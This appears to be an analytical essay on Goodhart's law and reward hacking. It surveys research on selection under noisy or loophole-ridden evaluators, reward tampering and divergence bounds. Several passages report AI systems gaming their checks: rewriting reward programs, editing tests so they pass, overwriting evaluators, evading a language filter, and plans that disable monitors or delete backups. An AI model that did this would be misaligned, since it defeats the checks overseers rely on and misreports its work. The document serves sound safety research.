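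Turner gives the example of a mother with a badly behaved child. One version of the child cares only about how his mother would rate his behaviour. He works hard until he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives better ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher. From then on, he looks for whatever raises her ratings. The other version cares about working hard. He may be wrong about what hard work requires, but he gains nothing by fooling himself.

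Other researchers disputed this in the discussion that followed. One objection was that if the agent is very capable, some powerful process has already selected the two or three plans from all those it might have thought of. Whether they are safe depends on that process, so a short list does not by itself make them safe.

A more serious objection was that reflection protects the agent's standards, not the designers'. Suppose that during training people several times mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the agent for producing them. The agent may come to want pictures. It can then reflect carefully, avoid self-deception, and still make pictures instead of diamonds. In Yudkowsky's terms, a reflective agent has a reason to close the gap between $U$ and $T$ but none to close the gap between $T$ and $V$.

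Critics also pointed out that people throughout history have talked themselves into cults and ruinous ideologies, even though they reflect and choose what to think about. An AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might come across as many bad ideas. Turner accepted that this made dangerous ideas look more common than he had assumed, but he still held that an agent that sometimes stumbles on one is much better off than an agent whose goal is to find them.

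I'd put the result of this exchange as follows.

Turner's reply refutes the strongest form of the argument, because searching over every plan is a design choice that intelligence doesn't require. The reply does not change the gap between target and values.

### From a large error to a defeated safeguard

Selection statistics predict that the winner's score will be too high, but not where the error comes from. Whether selection favors plans that defeat a safeguard depends on whether defeating it raises the score. Consider the hundred plans again, with true values and noise that both have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose each has a 1% chance of disabling a monitor. If disabling the monitor affects neither a plan's score nor its value, the winner disables it 1% of the time, as often as a plan picked at random. If it adds 3 points to the score and nothing to the value, the winner disables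 it about 30% of the time. If the evaluator notices and takes off 3 points, the winner almost never disables it. The winner's score is well above its true value in all three cases, so a large overestimate doesn't indicate that a safeguard has failed.

The pool may also contain no plan that exploits a loophole. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some error is certain however well the designers specify the goal, because a model can't represent the goal perfectly, learns from limited data and stops training short of the best solution. It adds that without a mathematical description of these errors, nobody can tell them apart from errors that become disastrous under strong optimization. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the errors would let a plan past a particular check.

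Yudkowsky concedes part of this, writing in *Goodhart's Curse* that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". The essay then gives a case, credited to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, where the curse does little damage. Two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are positively correlated and jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Only $Y$ is visible, and the goal is a high $X$. As with the hundred plans, picking the option with the highest $Y$ is still the best strategy and will probably give a very high $X$.

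Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, work through the same case and find the visible measure inefficient but not useless. They warn against relying on this example because heavy-tailed errors behave differently and because value and error are not independent in real plans. For instance, complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

A high correlation between score and true value is not enough to make selection safe. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an early version of what became a four-way classification, gives an example in which the score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with each number equally likely. The true value equals the score, except that a score of 1,000 has a true value of 0. The correlation is about 0.99. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 random draws gives an average true value of about 900. With 1,000 draws, the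 average falls to about 367, because most of the time at least one draw is the worthless option with the perfect score. The scores contain no noise, so scoring the options again would change nothing.

Yudkowsky's own hint about the missing conditions is similar. An AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness might cover everything in microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. An AI that maximized happiness would produce more smiles than there are now, but perhaps only one in $10^{30}$ of the possible smiles. The two measures agree over the ordinary range, but the outcome that maximizes one is far from the outcome that maximizes the other.

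None of these examples includes a safeguard. Yudkowsky addresses safeguards in a separate argument about what he calls the *nearest unblocked* strategy. Designers see an AI doing something they dislike and add a penalty for it. The AI's best remaining option is then often a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover, because the variant keeps whatever made the original score well. For example, an AI told to make people happy gives them heroin, the designers forbid heroin, and the AI finds another drug with much the same effect. Similarly, when a law bans a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to one that differs just enough to be legal.

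This goes further than the optimizer's curse because it predicts what the error will be about. The search ends up just outside the rule, which is circumvention by any reasonable definition. But the argument holds only if the AI is searching for anything that meets its original criterion, the range of possible actions is too rich for anyone to list every variant, and the AI lacks a complete account of what people value in that domain. In noughts and crosses, a program forbidden to play in the centre has no other square that works like the centre, and its designers can confirm this by checking all nine squares. In the heroin case, the search finds a substitute because the definition of happiness still rewards drugging people and the ban covers only one drug. If the ban covered every such drug, a harder search would not get round it.

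## The view that the cause is what the evaluator leaves unchecked

The ban on heroin failed because it left out similar drugs. According to the third view of selection, safeguards generally fail this way, and noise and search size matter much less.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the evaluator scores each plan by how many gigabytes it will free, which it measures perfectly. One plan deletes old log files and frees 60 gigabytes. Another deletes the log files and all the backups, and frees 400. The second plan wins. It would win again if the evaluator scored both plans a thousand times, and it had only one rival, so neither luck nor a wide search explains why it won.

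### An evaluator without noise

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put this situation into mathematical form. They study agents that learn from rewards, where a reward is the score an agent receives for the state it is in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{r}(s)$, and a fixed function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

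$$\hat{r}(s) = C_s(\dot{r}(s))$$

In most states, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In a few, the observed reward is badly wrong, by the same amount on every visit. In a real example from the paper, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. In a hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

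Most learning methods can cope with noisy rewards because those are right on average, but corrupted rewards are not, and more experience of them may not help. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each possible world with a mirror image. In one world, the shower reward is false and baking cakes is valuable. In its mirror image, every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$, and the corruption changes so that the robot observes the same rewards. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the same total, so it can't do well in both. Even the best strategy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst strategy.

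The theorem is less surprising than it sounds because it allows any corruption. If the observed reward could be any function of the true reward, it carries no information about the true reward. Designers usually know more, for instance that scores are reliable in the laboratory where they built the robot, but they have to learn this from something other than the scores.

### Three kinds of gap

An evaluator can miss a harm because it happens in an unmonitored channel. Suppose an agent can send web requests and emails, and a monitor scans only the web requests for customer data. The scoring rule penalizes leaks heavily, but a plan that leaks the data by email incurs no penalty.

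The scoring rule doesn't penalize the side effect of deleting backups. It counts only gigabytes, so the plan would still score 400 even if it openly listed every backup it will delete. Better monitoring would catch the leaked emails, but the company has to change the scoring rule to protect the backups.

A plan can also change the result of its own check. An agent that has to repair a program might edit the tests so that they always pass, and then correctly predict that every test will pass. The optimizer's curse concerns scores that are higher than what they estimate, but here the predicted and actual scores are equal. In Yudkowsky's terms, $U$ equals $T$ and the whole error lies between $T$ and $V$, so there is no estimation error for a statistical correction to remove.

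*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which is usually a computer program, from tampering with the information that the program receives. Editing the tests is an example of the first, and covering a camera is an example of the second. The paper's running example is a grid with one diamond and three rocks. The agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock there, so the most it can earn at any step without tampering is 1. If it rewrote the program to reward rocks and penalise diamonds, it could earn 3.

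Whether an agent gains by rewriting its reward program depends on which score it plans for. An agent that maximises the number its reward program will produce in future has a reason to rewrite it. Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that score future outcomes with the current program. That program gives three rocks in the goal area a score of −3, so these agents gain nothing by rewriting it to reward the rocks. The two kinds of agent can differ in this way even if they forecast equally well and search equally hard.

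A gap in the evaluator makes tampering possible, but not every model learns to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe two sets of training experiments in which a model writing programs could overwrite its evaluator. In one, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up hacking the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs solved the problem. The models in that study typically tried to tamper, failed, went back to honest work and later succeeded at tampering, most readily when honest rewards were scarce. In the other set, only two of eight models learned to hack without first training on examples of it.

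Designers often can't close the gaps in what an evaluator checks. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains why by comparing a reward function to a legal contract. Economists gave up long ago on contracts that cover every eventuality, because nobody can foresee them all and some terms cost too much to write or enforce. The paper recommends that AI researchers likewise expect a permanent difference between what they specify and what people want, and design around it.

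### One loophole plan in a thousand

A variation on the hundred-plans example shows how a gap in the evaluator's checks and selection combine. Ordinary plans again have true values that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the evaluator now scores them exactly. One plan in 1,000 uses a loophole that gives it a score of 6, though its true value is −10.

Let $p$ be the loophole rate, here 0.001, and $m_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ standard bell-curve draws. A pool of $N$ plans contains no loophole plan with probability $(1-p)^N$. If it does contain one, that plan wins, because an ordinary plan scores above 6 only about once in a billion. The winner's expected value is therefore

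$$(1-p)^N\, m_N \;-\; 10\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^N\bigr]$$

| Plans | Chance that the pool holds a loophole plan | Winner's expected value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | −10.0 | 16.0 |

With 100 plans, the loophole produces an average overestimate of 1.5, close to the 1.77 that noise alone produced in a pool of the same size, so someone who looked only at averages could easily confuse the two. But noise makes nearly every winner's score slightly too high, whereas with the loophole the winner's score is exactly right nine times in ten and 16 points too high the tenth time.

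Scoring every plan 16 times cut the overestimate caused by noise to 0.15. Repeated scoring doesn't change the results in this table, because a loophole plan scores 6 every time. A Bayesian correction helps only if the prior includes the loophole, since someone who believed that the evaluator was exact would see nothing to correct. Someone who knew that one plan in 1,000 scores 6 by cheating would treat a 6 as near-proof of cheating.

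How often the selected plan uses the loophole still depends on how many plans are compared and how rare the loophole is. A plan picked at random uses it 0.1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of ten uses it almost ten times as often. The chance passes one half at 693 plans, and if the loophole were a hundred times rarer, it would take about a hundred times as many. A little selection is still worthwhile, because the selected plan's expected value peaks at about 1.7 with around 35 plans, then falls.

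It also matters how high the loophole plans score. If they scored 3 instead of 6, one would win about 8% of the time with 100 plans and 16% with 1,000, but almost never with 10,000, because by then some ordinary plan nearly always scores above 3. In that case a wide enough search makes the loophole harmless. (This relies on true values having no upper limit.)

Wahi works through a similar case with five possible outputs and no noise. The output with the highest score has a true reward of only 0.1 and comes up once in 200 draws. A random draw has an average true reward of 0.31. Best-of-N raises this average to 0.68 with eight draws, but by 90 draws the average is below that of a random draw, and it keeps falling towards 0.1. When Wahi moves the worst error to the most common output, which makes up half of all draws and has a true reward of zero, selection lowers the average true reward from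 the start.

In these examples, correcting the evaluator works better than limiting the search, which supports the third view on that point. Limiting the search to 35 plans caps the selected plan's value at about 1.7 and still leaves a 3% chance of disaster. If the evaluator instead gave loophole plans their true score of −10, the best of 10,000 plans would be worth 3.85 on average.

### Random errors and loopholes in training

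The best experimental comparison of noise and loopholes comes from Egashira and colleagues, who also tried versions of their arithmetic grader that made random mistakes. With a perfect grader, training raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors slowed the improvement but left final accuracy about the same.

The loopholes did more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect grader, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" was enough to pass, and 0.6% when "python" was. Models trained with "Certainly" opened their answers with the word and then mostly reasoned as before. Because nearly every answer earned full marks, training did little to improve them. Models trained with "python" began writing bits of code and making up the output instead of doing the arithmetic they had been able to do.

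The number of grading errors doesn't explain these results. In another version, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. Egashira and colleagues then had the grader accept wrong answers on only one side, so it accepted strictly fewer of them. The models ended up worse, probably because the one-sided errors taught them to guess consistently too high or too low.

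One test comes closer to circumvention. The grader used a language-detection program to reject every answer in English, even correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model kept writing in English but learned to insert repetitive English words that got its answers past the detector. The check was arbitrary and the OLMo model was solving the problems correctly, but it learned to defeat a filter without being told to.

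Zhang's programming exercises show that persistent errors are less harmful when the model can't target them. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training score by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted did not grow over 800 training steps.

This evidence has limits. Random errors are not always mild. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, they lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though the training set-up may explain part of that. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none trained agents on long tasks with many steps. Training also changes the generator, so these results do not directly apply to best-of-N, where the loophole rate stays fixed.

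### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal. The classification includes both noise and loopholes.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise, so it includes the optimizer's curse as well as the effect of fixed quirks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in their simple model a higher score still means a better expected result.

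In extremal Goodhart, the measure works over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. One cause is fitting a rule to too little data. Another is a real change in how the measure relates to the goal, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. The loophole plans that score 6 are an example of extremal Goodhart, since scores track value perfectly among ordinary plans but not at all at that level.

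Causal Goodhart happens when someone's action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. An agent that edits its own tests likewise raises its score without doing better work. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "metric manipulation" and point out that, unlike regressional and extremal effects, causal effects require neither uncertainty nor misunderstanding.

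Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras after the British offered a reward for dead ones. A teacher's altering of grades can also be adversarial if her school pays her a bonus for good results. Whether an AI's editing of tests counts as causal or adversarial therefore depends on whether one treats the AI as its designers' tool or as a party with its own goals.

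Omitted harms such as the deleted backups don't fall into a single category in this scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss goals that depend on factors the measure leaves out. If an omitted factor varies the way people assumed the measure's random error would, they count it as extra noise and its effect as regressional. Otherwise, it tends to produce an extremal effect. By this test, a harm that varies a little from plan to plan is noise, even if it has the same obvious cause in every affected plan. The classification therefore doesn't separate noise from loopholes by whether a describable feature of the plan causes the error, which is the distinction that matters in this debate.

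### Scores that leave out something people value

The server example produces a bad result because of the numbers in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving something out is bound to do harm. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and are better off with more of any of them. A robot gets a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise that score. Resources are limited. A state $s$ is possible only if

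$$C(s) \le 0$$

where $C$ increases with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of the room. Each attribute also has a minimum.

Their first theorem applies if the world settles into a final state under a score that increases with every attribute it includes. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes. The score would then rise, so the state would not be final.

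Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If it shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, it first reaches 5 for each attribute and a total of 20, the highest possible. It then continues to about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1, which is lower than where it started.

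The first theorem doesn't establish that the final state is bad, since the minimum of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the total falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason such states are undesirable, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less while the attributes sacrificed for it keep falling.

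Contrary to a common objection, the model allows changes that improve everything at once. If all four attributes in the example start at 1, their squares add up to only 4, well below the limit of 100, so all four can rise. Such improvements become impossible only when the sum reaches the limit, but a robot that optimizes its score completely will end up there, and the theorem is about that end state.

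A better version of the objection targets the assumption that every attribute always uses up resources. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee wrote that assumptions of this type "are doing a lot of work" and restated the first theorem roughly as follows: if moving in one direction always makes more gains available in others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. The theorem therefore covers only omitted attributes that compete with the score. If diverse content keeps people on a site, for example, cutting it would reduce advertising revenue, so a system that maximized revenue would have a reason to preserve some diversity.

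Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to require the robot to leave all omitted attributes as they are, so that any rise in a suitably designed score is a real improvement. Another referee objected that the world changes by itself, so if a tree's height were an omitted attribute, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back. The other remedy is for people to revise the score regularly so that it covers what matters most at the time. This works only if the robot is unable to interfere with the revisions or has no reason to.

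Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from weaker assumptions about motivation. Their agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluator covers. The agent's objective combines its score with what its designers want. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into the uncovered aspects than its designers would like, and usually less, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible.

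However, the loss can be small. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluator checks only one, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives equal weight to its score and to its designers' wishes, it spends 80% of its effort on the checked aspect and 20% on the other. Total quality is then only about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

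Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If even a fixed fraction of the pairs needs its own check, and spending on evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of quality that anyone checks falls towards zero. But this calculation counts aspects of quality without weighting them by importance, and most of the unchecked pairs may matter very little.

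Both models are mainly about neglect, which can leave people worse off without defeating any safeguard. They apply to safeguards when keeping one in place uses resources and isn't counted in the score. For instance, if a monitor takes up a tenth of an agent's computing time and the evaluator counts only finished work, a plan that switches the monitor off gets more done and scores higher. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will move from exploiting what an evaluator doesn't cover to degrading the evaluator itself. They offer only a partial formal analysis of this shift, and their main theorem doesn't imply it.

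## Whether independent noise alone can select a harmful plan

The hundred plans with bell-curve noise fit the first view of selection, that chance errors only make chosen plans disappointing. But bell-curve noise hardly ever produces extreme errors, and evaluators may make them more often.

Thomas and Kwa examined this possibility in 2023, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the full theorems. A randomly drawn plan has score $S = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is its error. The key assumption is that $X$ is independent of $V$, so knowing a plan's true value gives no information about its error. This differs from independence across plans and independence across scorings. Both fixed quirks and fresh noise can satisfy this assumption.

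### Light and heavy tails

The theorems model hard selection as a random pick from the plans that score above a threshold $t$, as $t$ rises without limit. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose first that the tail is light, in the sense that

$$\frac{\Pr(X > t+1)}{\Pr(X > t)} \to 0$$

as $t$ grows. A bell curve meets this condition. If true values have a finite average but no upper limit, then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid S > t] \to \infty$. Harder selection keeps finding better plans.

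The other theorem covers errors that are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. If the tail of the true values is also sufficiently lighter than the tail of the errors, so that for some $p > 1$

$$\frac{t^p \Pr(V > t)}{\Pr(X > t)} \to 0,$$

then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid S \ge t] \to \mathbb{E}[V]$. The average true value of the selected plans falls back to that of a plan nobody selected.

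Suppose a plan scores 10. It might be worth 3, with an error of 7, or worth 0, with an error of 10. Under a standard bell curve, an error of 7 is about 120 billion times as likely as an error of 10, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the plan is worth 3. If the density of errors instead falls off as $1/x^4$, an error of 7 is only 4.2 times as likely. At a score of 100, the two possible errors are 97 and 100. The ratio then drops to 1.13, so the score is almost no evidence either way.

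| Errors | Ratio at a score of 10 | Ratio at a score of 100 | Winner's average true value as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 120 billion | about $10^{128}$ | approaches the best possible |
| Exponential tail (Laplace) | 20 | 20 | levels off between average and best |
| Power law, density $1/x^4$ | 4.2 | 1.13 | returns to average |

The last column comes from *Whether or Where?*, which proves the corresponding results for best-of-N when true values have an upper limit.

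The selected plan's true value usually rises before falling back to average. In the simulations in *Whether or Where?*, with up to 512 candidates, it peaked and then fell for Student's *t* errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. (Student's *t* looks like a bell curve with power-law tails, and fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.) With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory guarantees that it eventually falls. So a curve that has only risen so far doesn't prove that the tails are light.

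The true value of the selected candidates can start to fall even under fairly mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law errors. Their rough rule is that selection can become counterproductive once it keeps a smaller fraction of the candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is more a warning than a forecast, because the decline can start much later. In one of their examples, where the true values also had a power-law tail, it began only at about the top one in four million.

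### No worse than a random plan

However heavy the tails are, independent noise can't push the winner's average true value below that of an unselected plan. The proof is short. Suppose the generator draws N plans at random, and every plan's error comes from the same distribution whatever the plan is worth. Let $w(v)$ be the chance that a plan with true value $v$ wins. A better plan gets a higher score for the same error, so $w(v)$ never falls as $v$ rises. Two quantities that rise together can't have a negative covariance, and $w(V)$ averages $1/N$, so the winner's average true value is

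$$N\,\mathbb{E}[V\,w(V)] \;\ge\; N\,\mathbb{E}[V]\,\mathbb{E}[w(V)] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The argument also applies to the chance of selecting a harmful plan. If 2% of the generator's proposals have a true value low enough to count as harmful, the selected plan is harmful at most 2% of the time.

That is why some readers objected to the word "catastrophic". One pointed out that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and worried that an AI company could read the theorem as reassurance that even the worst case does no harm. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that the starting point may not be harmless, because if a very capable system proposes plans with enormous effects, a random one could be a disaster.

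I think both sides are right, because they are considering different generators. If a typical proposal is a slightly clumsy email, losing all the benefit of selection does little harm. If most proposals would break something important and the evaluator was supposed to screen them out, losing that benefit means they are no longer screened out. The noise doesn't favour harmful plans in either case.

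### When the worse plans are the noisier ones

The proof requires every plan's error to come from the same distribution. Yudkowsky's example of ten actions in *Goodhart's Curse* drops that requirement. Each action's score is its true worth plus unbiased bell-curve noise. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their noise has a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their noise has a standard deviation of 100.

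The best score among the good actions is usually about 12. Each of the five bad actions has about a 37% chance of beating that, so a bad action gets the highest score about nine times in ten. The highest-scoring action is worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for an action picked at random.

If the noise is redrawn each time an action is scored, averaging the scores fixes this, but slowly. A bad action still wins about 44% of the time with 16 scorings of each action, and less than 1% of the time with 100. A single scoring is enough if the decision-maker knows the noise levels and starts from a bell-curve prior with the correct mean of −5 and standard deviation of 15. The Bayesian correction then lowers a noisy action's score of 93 to about −3 and leaves a precise action's score of 12 at about 12. A bad action would need a score of more than 700 to win.

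Unequal noise causes harm here only because the bad actions are the noisy ones. If the noise level were unrelated to true value, the errors would again be independent of true value and the proof would apply.

*Whether or Where?* generalizes the example. If errors follow a bell curve whose spread depends on true value and is greatest at one particular value, the true value of the best-of-N winner approaches that value as N grows. This happens because a wider spread matters more at extreme scores than a higher true value does. A score of 100 requires an error of 45 standard deviations for one of Yudkowsky's good actions, but only 1.2 for a bad one. In simulations where the noise was greatest for the worst plans, selection did worse than random choice by 512 candidates. The evaluator's rank accuracy was still 83% in one of the settings where selection failed.

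### Many rounds of selection

A system that edits itself repeatedly can get steadily worse even if every single choice respects the limit. Hu and Tang prove this for the loops that rewrite their own instructions. Suppose every rewrite lowers true accuracy by the same amount $\delta$, and the system tests each round's $K$ rewrites on a fresh set of questions. Under greedy acceptance, the best-scoring rewrite replaces the current instruction with probability

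$$p = \Pr\left(u + \sigma \max_{k \le K} Z_k > \delta\right)$$

where $u$ is an error that all the rewrites share, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors particular to each one, and the $Z_k$ are standard bell-curve draws. True accuracy falls by $\delta p$ per round on average, while every accepted change reports a gain.

For example, if each rewrite lowers accuracy by 1 point, the system tests four per round, and the estimation errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the system accepts a rewrite in about 89% of rounds. It loses almost 18 points over 20 rounds, although each accepted rewrite appears to gain about 5 points. With a hundred times as many questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points and the expected loss over 20 rounds is under 2 points.

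This is consistent with the limit. In each round, all the rewrites are equally bad, so the winner is exactly as good as a random one. But the next round starts from the damaged instruction, so the losses add up. The generator still causes the harm, and noise prevents the test from filtering it out.

Hu and Tang found that after the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, so a generator that mostly makes instructions worse is easy to find. However, the rewrites weren't equally harmful, and real systems usually reuse the same questions, which the proposition doesn't cover. Exploratory runs on Banking77 seemed to show a real decline, but the preregistered runs did not reproduce it. The downward drift is therefore proven to be possible, but these experiments have not clearly shown it happening.

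### Errors that depend on true value

Unequal noise is one of many ways that errors can depend on a plan's true value. The loophole plans, which scored 6 but were worth −10, are the clearest example of this dependence because only very bad plans had an error of 16.

Errors that depend on a plan's true value can do damage even when they average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard bell curve. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a variance of 4, and the evaluator scores all other plans exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre plans, because an error of 8 is far more common than a plan truly worth 8. The paper gives the limit of the winner's true value as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre plans are still the most likely to get very high scores. Either way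 the true value stays bounded, whereas independent noise with equally light tails would let it rise forever. The example becomes harmful if the noisy plans are instead those worth between −2 and −1, because the selected plan's value then approaches −1, which is worse than the average of 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where harder selection makes the expected true value fall without limit. True values in this case are never above zero, and the errors have power-law tails that get heavier as plans get worse, so extreme errors are more common among worse plans. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so knowing the standard deviation of each plan's errors would not help.

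Papers on Goodhart's law define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law "weak" when pushing the score higher stops helping and "strong" when it starts to hurt. They detect the strong version from a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. With independent noise, even their strong version only brings the true value back down to average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and reserve "strong" for cases where the true value goes to its minimum. They add a "benign" version, in which score and true value become uncorrelated among the top scorers but the true value keeps rising.

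Their benign case has true values and errors that jointly follow a bell curve and may be correlated. Among plans that score above a high threshold $m$, the average true value is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}\; m$$

The selected plan's expected true value rises with $m$ as long as true values vary more than errors do. Otherwise it can fall, even without heavy tails. For example, if true values have a variance of 1, errors have a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, a plan's expected true value is −0.25 times its score, so a plan that scores 4 is worth −1 on average.

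In the strong case, true values follow an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. Worse plans tend to have larger errors, and the errors overall have a power-law tail. The selected plans' true value falls towards 0 as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. These two worked cases are not a general theory of dependence, but they contradict the rule that light tails are safe and heavy tails are dangerous. Heavy tails alone can cancel the benefit of selection, but selection is worse than a random pick only if the errors depend on the plans' true values.

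### Limiting how far the system moves

One guarantee comes from limiting how far the system's behaviour may move from a base model. It requires neither independence nor light tails, but it depends on the distance measure used.

Developers who train a model on human ratings usually penalize its KL divergence from the base model, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of an output that scores above 1,000, and training raises that chance to one in a hundred. Those outputs contribute at least 10 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Now suppose the base model's chance of a score above a million is one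 in $10^{18}$, and training raises it to one in 100,000. The contribution is still at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The model behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so the average true value of its outputs may hardly change. The theorem does not show that training will find such a model.

Chi-squared divergence averages the square of the probability ratio over the base model's outputs and subtracts 1. It increases from about 100,000 in the first of the same two examples to about 100 million in the second, while KL divergence decreases.

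Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors use it in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Let $r$ be the correlation between score and true value under the base model, and let $g_S$ and $g_V$ be the gains in average score and average true value over the base model, each in standard deviations. Then

$$g_V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g_S - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This follows from splitting the score into a part proportional to true value and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A shift in behaviour of size $\chi^2$ can change the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of its standard deviations, so the remainder can contribute at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ to the gain in score. Any gain beyond that must come from an increase in true value.

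For best-of-N, the chi-squared divergence is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. With bell-curve scores and a correlation of 0.99, the bound guarantees that the best of 100 plans is at least 1.5 standard deviations better than average. With 1,000 plans the guarantee shrinks to about 0.1, and with slightly more it disappears. For the hundred plans from earlier, where the correlation is only 0.71, the bound guarantees nothing, although the winner is 1.77 standard deviations better than average. A bound that covers every possible kind of dependence has to be this cautious. The bound is also restrictive in training, because the new model can't make any outcome enormously more likely than the base model does, so it suits a base model that is already capable.

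In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider family of limits, the Rényi divergences, one of which is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. They trained a small Qwen model on scores raised to powers as high as 10, which made the tails heavy but kept the outputs in the same order. Ratings from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under higher-order Rényi penalties. The stronger evaluator is itself a model, so its ratings only approximate true value. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the same change would not affect it.

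### Measurements of real reward models

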